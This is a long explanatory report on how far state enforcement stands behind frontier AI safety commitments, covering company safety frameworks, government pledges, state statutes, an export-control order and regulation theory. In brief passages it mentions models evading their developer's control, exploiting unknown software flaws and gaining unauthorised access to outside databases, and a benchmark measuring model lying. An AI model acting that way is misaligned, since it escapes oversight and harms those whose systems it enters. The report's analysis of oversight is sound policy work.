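# Frontier AI safety commitments and the degree of state enforcement behind them

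## What frontier AI developers have promised, and to whom

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models to test those models for dangerous abilities, and to protect or hold back any that have them. Companies first made these promises on their own or at a government's invitation, and since 2025 several legislatures have written parts of them into law. A company can be fined for breaking some of these commitments but risks only embarrassment for breaking others. In June 2026 the US government went further and ordered one developer to cut off access to two of its models.

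### The developers and the dangers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best-known examples. Legislators chose computing power as the legal threshold because they could measure it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two figures, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), although New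 York also requires the computing to have cost more than $100 million.

Computing power is only a proxy for danger, as the California legislature conceded in SB 53. It found that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control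 of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

Companies' own policies address similar risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists help with biological weapons and cyberattacks among the most common concerns. It also lists AI that automates AI research at the level of a human expert, which the California definition does not name. Some of these concerns were speculative when the first policies appeared, but by November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

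### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025.

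Most frameworks start from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added protections. Companies run tests, called evaluations, during and after training to see how close a model is to that threshold. If the model has reached it, the company applies safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. Others limit what users can get from the model. Many frameworks also set conditions for halting if the safeguards fall short. Of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development.

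Developers link tests to responses through if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated threshold. For example, one threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, current in late 2025, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of the kinds listed above. Before releasing a new model, the company's staff can run a trial in which novices attempt weapons-related planning tasks, some with the model's help and some without. If the novices with the model get much further, the model has crossed the threshold, and the company must tighten security around the weights and strengthen controls on use. If the model makes little difference, the company releases it under the ordinary protections.

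Test results are often unclear. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each could not rule out from their tests that a new model might help someone create a biological weapon. All three applied stronger safeguards as a precaution (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*).

The first promises that AI companies made to the US government did not include if-then commitments. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to have experts probe their models for cyber and biological risks. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how the results would affect release decisions. A company could have run every test, found something alarming and released the model without breaking its promises.

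If-then commitments vary in what they require when the condition is met. Meta's stated response to its highest risk level is to stop development, while NVIDIA's is a detailed risk assessment that a committee must approve. The conditions are also open to interpretation, since somebody has to decide what "significantly help" means. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits that risk managers use in aviation and nuclear power, so the company that wants to release a model usually also judges whether the model meets the condition.

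### Promises, codes, statutes and orders

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising to adopt internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any mechanism for enforcing it.

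The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also optional, but it sets out in detail how a company can meet its legal duties under the EU AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still meet those duties and find another way to show that it does.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and imposes a civil penalty if it does not. The statute lists the topics the framework must address, such as thresholds and cybersecurity, but the company decides what to say about each.

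An order is different in kind because it tells a particular company what to do now. On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the rationale but complied. It went beyond the letter of the directive and said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Scholars of regulation draw finer distinctions, most of which fit on a six-level scale from a company's own policy to a stop order.

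The backing for a safety practice can change over time. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen pledged to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU code then covered much the same practices, and California required large developers to publish their frameworks. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and complained only that their reporting was uneven. California therefore largely added a fine to an existing practice. This raises the question of which kind of backing changes what a company does: its own word, a signature on a code, the prospect of a fine, or a direct order.

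### What enforcement consists of

A rule has force only if someone detects that a company has departed from it, a body with authority finds that the departure is a breach, and a sanction follows. Commitments can fail at any of these points.

California's statute makes some provision for each. For detection, it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The statute also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. It does not require an outside audit. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less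 for the biggest developers.

Illinois has gone further on detection. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain each deviation, and the attorney general receives the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Levi and colleagues explain.

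A suspected breach can draw public accusations and official attention without leading to a sanction. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Later that month California's attorney general said his team was watching OpenAI and Anthropic closely (Cheng, *Rob Bonta: We're Looking Very Closely at OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Neither the allegation nor the attorney general's statement is a finding of breach. The June export control order did not need such a finding. The government cited national security, and by the next day Anthropic had said it would take the models offline.

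### The instruments from July 2023 to December 2026

The White House commitments of July 2023 came first, followed by the first company framework that September and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and in December of that year China's AI Industry Alliance released pledges by 17 Chinese companies. The EU's code of practice appeared in 2025, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with a similar law. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, and Anthropic received the export control directive. In July Illinois enacted its audit law, while the federal government negotiated with companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models, as Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework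 in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities came at the end of September. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines under their nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

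### What counts as constraint

A commitment constrains a developer when the developer spends money or gives up profit because of it, for example by improving security, delaying a release or turning customers away. Showing that the commitment was the reason is harder, because nobody can directly observe what the developer would have done without it.

Anthropic's response to the June order is easy to classify. The company cut off every customer's access to its top models while saying that the order's reasoning was wrong, so it is hard to believe it would have done so without the order. The safeguards that three developers added in 2025 are harder to classify. They burdened the companies and followed from their own frameworks, but a company with no framework might have added them anyway for fear of lawsuits or bad press if something went wrong.

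Publishing a framework does not by itself constrain a company. A company that writes its own rules can describe what it already does, or set its thresholds so high that no model will reach them for years. It can also change the rules without anyone's approval, although SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is following its framework. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance as of early 2026, partly because public information was scarce and no standardised outside audits existed.

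There is still a reasonable case for publication. Employees, journalists and prosecutors can hold a company to a public text in a way they cannot with an internal memo, and in California a large developer that makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance risks a penalty. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach by arguing that companies hold much of the expertise. The state lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. This should leave legislators better informed when they write stricter rules.

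This kind of verification still measures a company against a standard it wrote itself. Even the Illinois audits test whether companies comply with their own frameworks, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) makes clear. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year without changing anything it does. Evidence that commitments constrain a company therefore has to come from its conduct, such as a delayed release or a model kept unreleased, along with some reason to think the company would otherwise have gone ahead.

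## How regulation scholars grade state involvement

Regulation scholars were studying industries in which companies write or police some of their own rules long before any company published an AI safety framework. They described many arrangements that fall between a private company policy and a government order, and disagreed about which ones change what companies do. They developed their categories for drug factories, coal mines, nursing homes and international treaties, but most also fit AI developers.

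### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

The criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) began *Enforced Self-Regulation* with the problem that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. Companies can often inspect themselves more thoroughly. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for more than a week, while the government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors also know the products better and can set traps. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them.

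A company that is better able to regulate itself is not necessarily more willing to do so, and Braithwaite called this the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation. A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money and others that do not affect its profits. It will even stop some that are profitable in the short term, if managers think strictness will keep employees committed to the rules. For other profitable violations, managers will commonly ignore their own inspectors' recommendations.

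Braithwaite's remedy was enforced self-regulation, in which the state compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances and then makes those rules binding. Citizens' groups can comment on the draft before an agency approves it or sends it back as too weak. The company then pays for an internal inspection group, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The law also punishes any breach of the approved rules.

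Braithwaite's scheme could make accounting violations easier to prosecute. Most countries required company accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards. These requirements were so vague that an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend what it had done. Under the scheme, each company would have to write specific accounting rules and get them approved, so a prosecutor would only need to show that the company had broken its own rules.

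California's SB 53 resembles the scheme Braithwaite proposed, but it is weaker because no agency has to approve a developer's safety framework first. Developers must still publish and follow their frameworks or risk a penalty, whereas a company can ignore a voluntary policy at will.

### How the state can stand behind self-regulation

The legal scholar Julia Black described four types of relationship between a government and a self-regulating industry in a 1996 article, *Constitutionalising Self-Regulation*, and restated them in *Decentring Regulation* (2001). In voluntary self-regulation, the government plays no part, direct or indirect. In coerced self-regulation, the industry makes and imposes its own rules, but only because it fears legislation. In sanctioned self-regulation, the industry writes rules and the government approves them. In mandated self-regulation, the government requires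 or designates an industry body to make and enforce rules within a framework the government sets.

Readers cannot tell from the text of the rules alone whether self-regulation is voluntary or coerced, because two companies could publish identical safety frameworks, one out of conviction and the other to head off a bill. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recounts that companies made the American pledges of 2023 after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. Whether those pledges were voluntary in Black's sense depends on what the companies thought Congress would do without them.

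Many AI commitments also fit none of Black's types. When a company makes a promise at a government's invitation, the government is involved, but it has not approved any rules or required anyone to write them. An Australian government guide that Black describes has a closer category, quasi-regulation, which covers rules without legal force that carry a government "halo", such as codes that a government endorses or agreements between government and industry. The guide reserves the term co-regulation for codes with some support in legislation, for example where a government expects an industry to have a code and can impose one if the industry has none.

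### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator can also become stricter or more lenient as a company's behaviour changes. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommended a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates with a company until it cheats, then punishes it, then forgives it once it complies again. They argued that this works on companies with different motives, because it makes cheating expensive for those that care only about profit and avoids treating those that want to behave responsibly as crooks, which might destroy their goodwill.

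*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most regulatory activity should take place. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. The last two steps are to suspend the company's licence temporarily and, at the peak, to revoke it permanently. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The state begins with self-regulation and moves up to enforced self-regulation if companies abuse its trust. The next level is direct regulation in which officials choose when to punish, and the top level is direct regulation in which punishment is automatic.

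The middle of the pyramid matters because a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it. An agency whose only sanction is taking a television station off the air will find it politically impossible to punish any but the most extraordinary offences, and the station knows this. Governments sometimes use drastic powers against AI developers, as in the June 2026 order to Anthropic. But a developer that expects such an order only in a national security emergency has little reason to fear one over a late or incomplete risk assessment.

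Intermediate steps also discourage stalling. A company that expects to comply eventually can still gain by negotiating for a year, because it postpones the expense of complying and may win concessions. That gain disappears if penalties and inspections increase while the company negotiates.

Ayres and Braithwaite also predicted that a higher peak would make gentle methods work better at the base. They cited a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which identified a group of "benign big guns" that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. This evidence is suggestive at best. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, and an agency too close to its industry would also leave its powers unused.

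The pyramid is of limited help to a regulator that doesn't know who is breaking the rules. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) asked what enforcement theories could offer a regulator with weak detection and inflexible inspections, when so much research concerned what inspectors do after they arrive on site. This limitation is serious for AI because outsiders can see so little of companies' compliance.

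### Why binding rules can go unchecked

The classifications so far suggest a single scale from less state involvement to more. Scholars of international law have reason to be wary of such a scale, because treaties often bind countries without giving anyone the power to enforce them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal force into three properties. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, precision is how clearly the rule specifies what they must do, and delegation is how far the parties have given someone else authority to interpret and apply it.

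Each property can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water was binding and quite precise, but it delegated almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Early European competition law was binding but mostly vague, and it worked because courts and officials had the authority to fill in the details over time.

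Abbott and colleagues listed the eight combinations of high and low values in rough order of legal force, giving obligation the most weight. They warned that readers should take the list "indicatively, not as a strict ordering". The order becomes arbitrary towards the bottom. For instance, it is not obvious whether a precise promise that nobody supervises has more legal force than a vague promise overseen by a small office.

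A precise rule can also constrain less than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues gave the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour, who might slow down more for a sign that says "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55. Likewise, an exact capability threshold that no model will reach for years may constrain a company less than a vague commitment. Schuett and colleagues described the choice between broad principles and specific rules for AI as a spectrum. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than broad principles, but they become outdated sooner and can encourage companies to tick boxes. They recommended starting mostly with principles, on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They added that regulators or third parties would have to supervise companies closely, since otherwise each company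 would decide for itself what a broad principle means.

### Orderings already proposed for AI

AI researchers have produced several rankings of their own. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues set out three measures governments could combine to secure compliance with safety standards: encouraging voluntary self-regulation and certification, giving regulators the power to detect and penalise violations, and requiring a licence to develop or release a model. They thought self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models but could help build the infrastructure for formal regulation.

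*Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use. It compares four scenarios and finds industry self-regulation the weakest. In that scenario, companies set the standards, and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Self-regulation supports twelve of the mechanisms but blocks three, and no other scenario blocks any. Those three need a trusted outside verifier, which the scenario assumes does not exist. The obstacle is therefore mainly the missing verifier, since an industry could set up an independent certifier without any new law.

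*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes voluntary industry commitments from what it counts as regulation because the companies that issue them have no mandate to govern. It makes an exception for commitments that carry a presumption of conformity, meaning the law presumes that a company following them is meeting its legal duties. FindLaw's reference entry on self-regulation likewise treats codes that "presumptively apply" as a separate grade of legal force. A company can depart from such a code, but must then show that its alternative meets the same goals. A legal presumption is a useful dividing line between a pledge and a code backed by statute, because ignoring the code has a legal consequence even though signing it is optional.

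Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asked the same six questions of six governance arrangements, from American sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of AI companies, rather than grading them on a scale of state involvement. One question was whether an independent body could obtain information, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost ordered the cases by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. The ratings are one person's judgements, and Rost acknowledged that the sample could not separate the effects of more capable AI from those of weaker institutions. Still, asking the same questions of every arrangement makes it easier to see where two of them differ.

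### Six levels and five questions

These classifications can be combined into a six-level scale, with five questions to ask about any instrument on it. The table gives the typical answers.

| Level | Who writes the rule? | Is it optional? | Who checks? | What is the sanction? | Can the state stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company policy | The company | Yes, and the company can change it alone | The company | Damage to reputation | No |
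| 2. Pledge to a government | The company and the government, by negotiation | Yes | Usually only the company | Damage to reputation and to relations with the government | No |
| 3. Voluntary government testing | The company and a state body agree the terms | Yes | The state body | Same as level 2 | No |
| 4. Code backed by statute | Officials or experts, usually with advice from industry | The code is, the duties behind it are not | A regulator | A penalty for breaching the duties | Not through the code itself |
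| 5. Statutory duty | The legislature, or the company under a duty to write it | No | A regulator, prosecutor or auditor | A legal penalty, usually a fine | Not through the duty itself |
| 6. Permission or stop order | The state | No | The state | A penalty for defying the state | Yes |

The question of who writes the rule comes from Braithwaite, whose scheme depends on companies drafting rules that an agency can reject. The question of whether a rule is optional corresponds to what Abbott and colleagues call obligation, and the question of who checks is one part of what they call delegation. The last two questions come from the enforcement pyramid. They are separate because a rich company may choose to pay a fine and carry on, while a suspended licence is meant to end the activity. Precision has no question of its own, since a rule can be vague or exact at any level, but it affects the answers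 to the others because nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

The order of the levels is only approximate. Suppose one developer has a statutory duty to follow its own safety framework, but no outsider inspects its work. Another has no such duty but lets a government institute test each model before release. The first is at level 5 and the second at level 3, yet officials know far more about the second developer's models. Higher levels do not always have more detailed rules either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation does, and that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to rules not yet written.

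Most developers are also subject to several levels of state involvement at once. A company may have its own policy, a pledge to the White House and a duty under California law, all covering the same tests. If it delays a model, the reason could be any of these three, or fear that another requirement will follow.

The scale describes the legal form of a commitment, not its effect. Abbott and colleagues insisted on the same distinction for treaties. If scholars included compliance in the definition of a "hard" rule, they could not test whether hard rules produce more compliance.

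### When it pays to comply

The simplest theory of why a sanction would change behaviour is a comparison of costs. Braithwaite took it from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who assumed that a firm weighs the cost of complying against the probability of detection multiplied by what detection would cost it. In symbols, the firm complies when

C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F is the fine, and L is any other loss that follows, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

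Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue faces a safety requirement that would cost it $10 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which the developer takes in as revenue in about 18 minutes. Even if detection were certain, the developer would save $9 million by breaking the rule, so the fine could never be sufficient on its own. A prosecutor could change the result by counting violations separately, but would need more than ten for the fines to exceed the cost of complying.

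Now suppose the fine is 3 per cent of annual turnover, the ceiling the EU sets for providers of general-purpose models. For this company that is $900 million, so compliance pays once the chance of detection exceeds 10 divided by 900, or about 1.1 per cent.

The chance that a breach ends in a fine is lower than the chance that it is detected, because the authorities must also pursue the case and win it. If half of all breaches come to light, the authorities pursue one in five of those, and they win half of their cases, only 5 per cent of breaches end in a fine. The expected cost of a breach is then $45 million with a $900 million fine, still well above the $10 million cost of complying, but only $50,000 with a $1 million fine.

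The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the fine, so raising one does little when the other is close to zero. An excellent audit system backed by a trivial fine, or an enormous fine that nobody could impose, would barely change this company's calculation.

The other losses from being caught can matter more than the fine. With a $1 million fine and a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the company should comply if those losses would exceed $99 million. That is about a third of one per cent of its annual revenue, and a scandal that drove away a few large customers could easily cost more. A weak statute might therefore still change behaviour if an official finding of breach damaged the company's reputation enough.

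Stricter rules can make compliance worse. In the example, a developer that expects a breach to cost $45 million will accept a requirement costing $10 million but ignore one costing $60 million. Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed that this can happen across an industry. As a standard tightens, the firms that still comply do better, but more firms decide to risk the penalty, and past some point overall performance falls. For AI developers, the most expensive requirement may be to delay or withhold a model. If a delay would cost $1 billion in lost profit, even a guaranteed fine of $900 million would not deter a breach. The state would need a larger penalty or the power to stop the release.

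Companies rarely know their chance of being caught, and Ayres and Braithwaite noted that a regulator with several sanctions can exploit this uncertainty by bluffing. Some companies obey the law simply because it is the law.

### Rival predictions

Some scholars expect reputation and peer pressure to be enough to make companies act responsibly without state enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews with executives whose companies had been through public scandals. The scandals rarely did serious financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about their own and their company's good name. Researchers who accompanied nursing home inspectors found that for-profit homes often agreed to costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. The nursing home evidence is stronger because the homes actually spent money, while executives have a reason to describe themselves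 as responsible. If AI developers behave in the same way, their own policies and pledges should lead them to delay models or pay for extra safeguards even when no law is in prospect.

A more cynical view is that companies join voluntary schemes to reassure customers and legislators, which a public commitment does whether or not the company changes its behaviour. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes research suggesting that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. Companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to want that benefit. If this view is right, AI developers that sign pledges will behave no better than those that refuse, and will drop a promise once it becomes expensive to keep.

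Black's category of coerced self-regulation points to a third possibility, that voluntary rules work when companies believe a law will follow if the rules fail. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the evaders was credible. These figures are only one official's impression, but they suggest why a threat could affect companies that never expect to be its target, since few managers want to bear a cost that a cheating rival avoids. The rest of the industry also has an interest in disciplining the cheat, whose conduct could bring stricter rules for everyone. If the theory holds for AI, safety practices should improve when legislators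 are close to acting and slip when the threat of legislation recedes.

Heavy sanctions may also backfire. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that companies facing a punitive regulator look for loopholes, the state writes more rules to close them, and both sides end up arguing about simple, visible violations while deeper problems go unaddressed. Companies also teach one another how to resist. Braithwaite had earlier interviewed a drug company executive who said that if his firm fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. A developer with this attitude would do only what a statute listed. It might drop voluntary safety tests it used to run, or have lawyers write its risk reports to disclose as little as possible. It could then be less careful than it was before the law and still pass every inspection.

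## Placing pledges, company policies and voluntary testing on the scale

Company frameworks, pledges and testing agreements carry no fine and give no government the power to halt a model. They differ in who writes them, how a company can get out of them, and who checks compliance.

| Instrument | Level | Who wrote it? | How can a company get out? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | 1 | The company | By amending the text | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers it has picked |
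| White House commitments, July 2023 | 2 | The White House and the companies | By ceasing to honour them | Nobody in particular |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 2 | Governments and companies | By ceasing to honour them, or by changing its own thresholds | Mainly the company |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 2 | Governments, companies and researchers | By ceasing to honour it | Independent evaluators, where the company thinks it appropriate |
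| Testing agreements with the US and British institutes | 3 | The institute and the company | By withholding a model | The institute |
| US executive order, June 2026 | 3 | The president, with details left to federal agencies and developers | By not taking part | The National Security Agency and other agencies |

### Company frameworks

Anthropic can change its framework without anyone else's permission. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and cannot veto changes. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until it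 is in force.

The company uses this power often. Anthropic's (2026) online version history listed eight versions by May 2026, and version 3.4 was the ninth. Some amendments tightened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trustees the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. The July amendment reduced the number of employees entitled to see Anthropic's full risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the February 2026 rewrite, says that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

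Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They need approval from the board and the trustees only when their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An outside review of a risk report is compulsory if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers cannot judge it. The trustees can also ask for a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the new reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

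Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay a model.

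These conditions do not cover a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worries critics of competition between developers. In such a race, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a delay but does not promise one. The company explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against a unilateral pause, but it also means that the commitment is weakest when competition makes breaking it most profitable.

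Other developers' frameworks have similar conditions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than that developer. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

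In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The company made this judgement itself. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI offered only initial guidelines for such documents and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

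OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This strengthens outside checking because the assessors can see things that the public cannot. It is still a level 1 arrangement, since no government takes part and OpenAI could decline to renew it.

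The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's own governance bodies and warns that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defines its highest risk level relative to other models. A model reaches that level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not qualify. A leadership team at Meta decides whether to approve a release.

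xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which includes numerical limits. One is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Another is that it should lie less than half of the time on a benchmark called MASK, which measures whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure. An outsider with access to the model could check both limits, which is more than most frameworks allow. But a model could meet the second while lying in 49 per cent of the tests, so the precision does not make it demanding.

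Statutes now require some of these companies to follow a published framework, but that framework may not be the same document as the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, uses separate compliance documents where SB 53's requirements exceed or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's attorney general therefore may not be able to enforce every promise in the policy.

### Promises made to governments

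The White House commitments of July 2023 covered eight subjects, including outside testing, security for model weights, public reports on what models could do, and ways to mark AI-generated content. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them first, and eight more companies joined that September. Many of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they required nothing new for products already in use. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text set no deadline for completing the work and named no one to check it.

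The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more exacting. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, this is the strongest commitment in any of the pledges, since it makes no exception for what competitors do.

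Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could raise an inconvenient one and still claim to be keeping its pledge. The text recommends taking advice from trusted parties, including the company's home government "as appropriate", but no government has to agree to the thresholds. The duty to publish is easier to enforce through public pressure, because anyone can check on the due date whether a company has published its framework. However, companies may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk.

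The US government returned to pledges in September 2026 with its "morally binding" Joint Commitment, and France followed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. By the next day, the parties had not settled on a single official version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and noted that the list remained open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI. The Canadian copy called for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) added verification.

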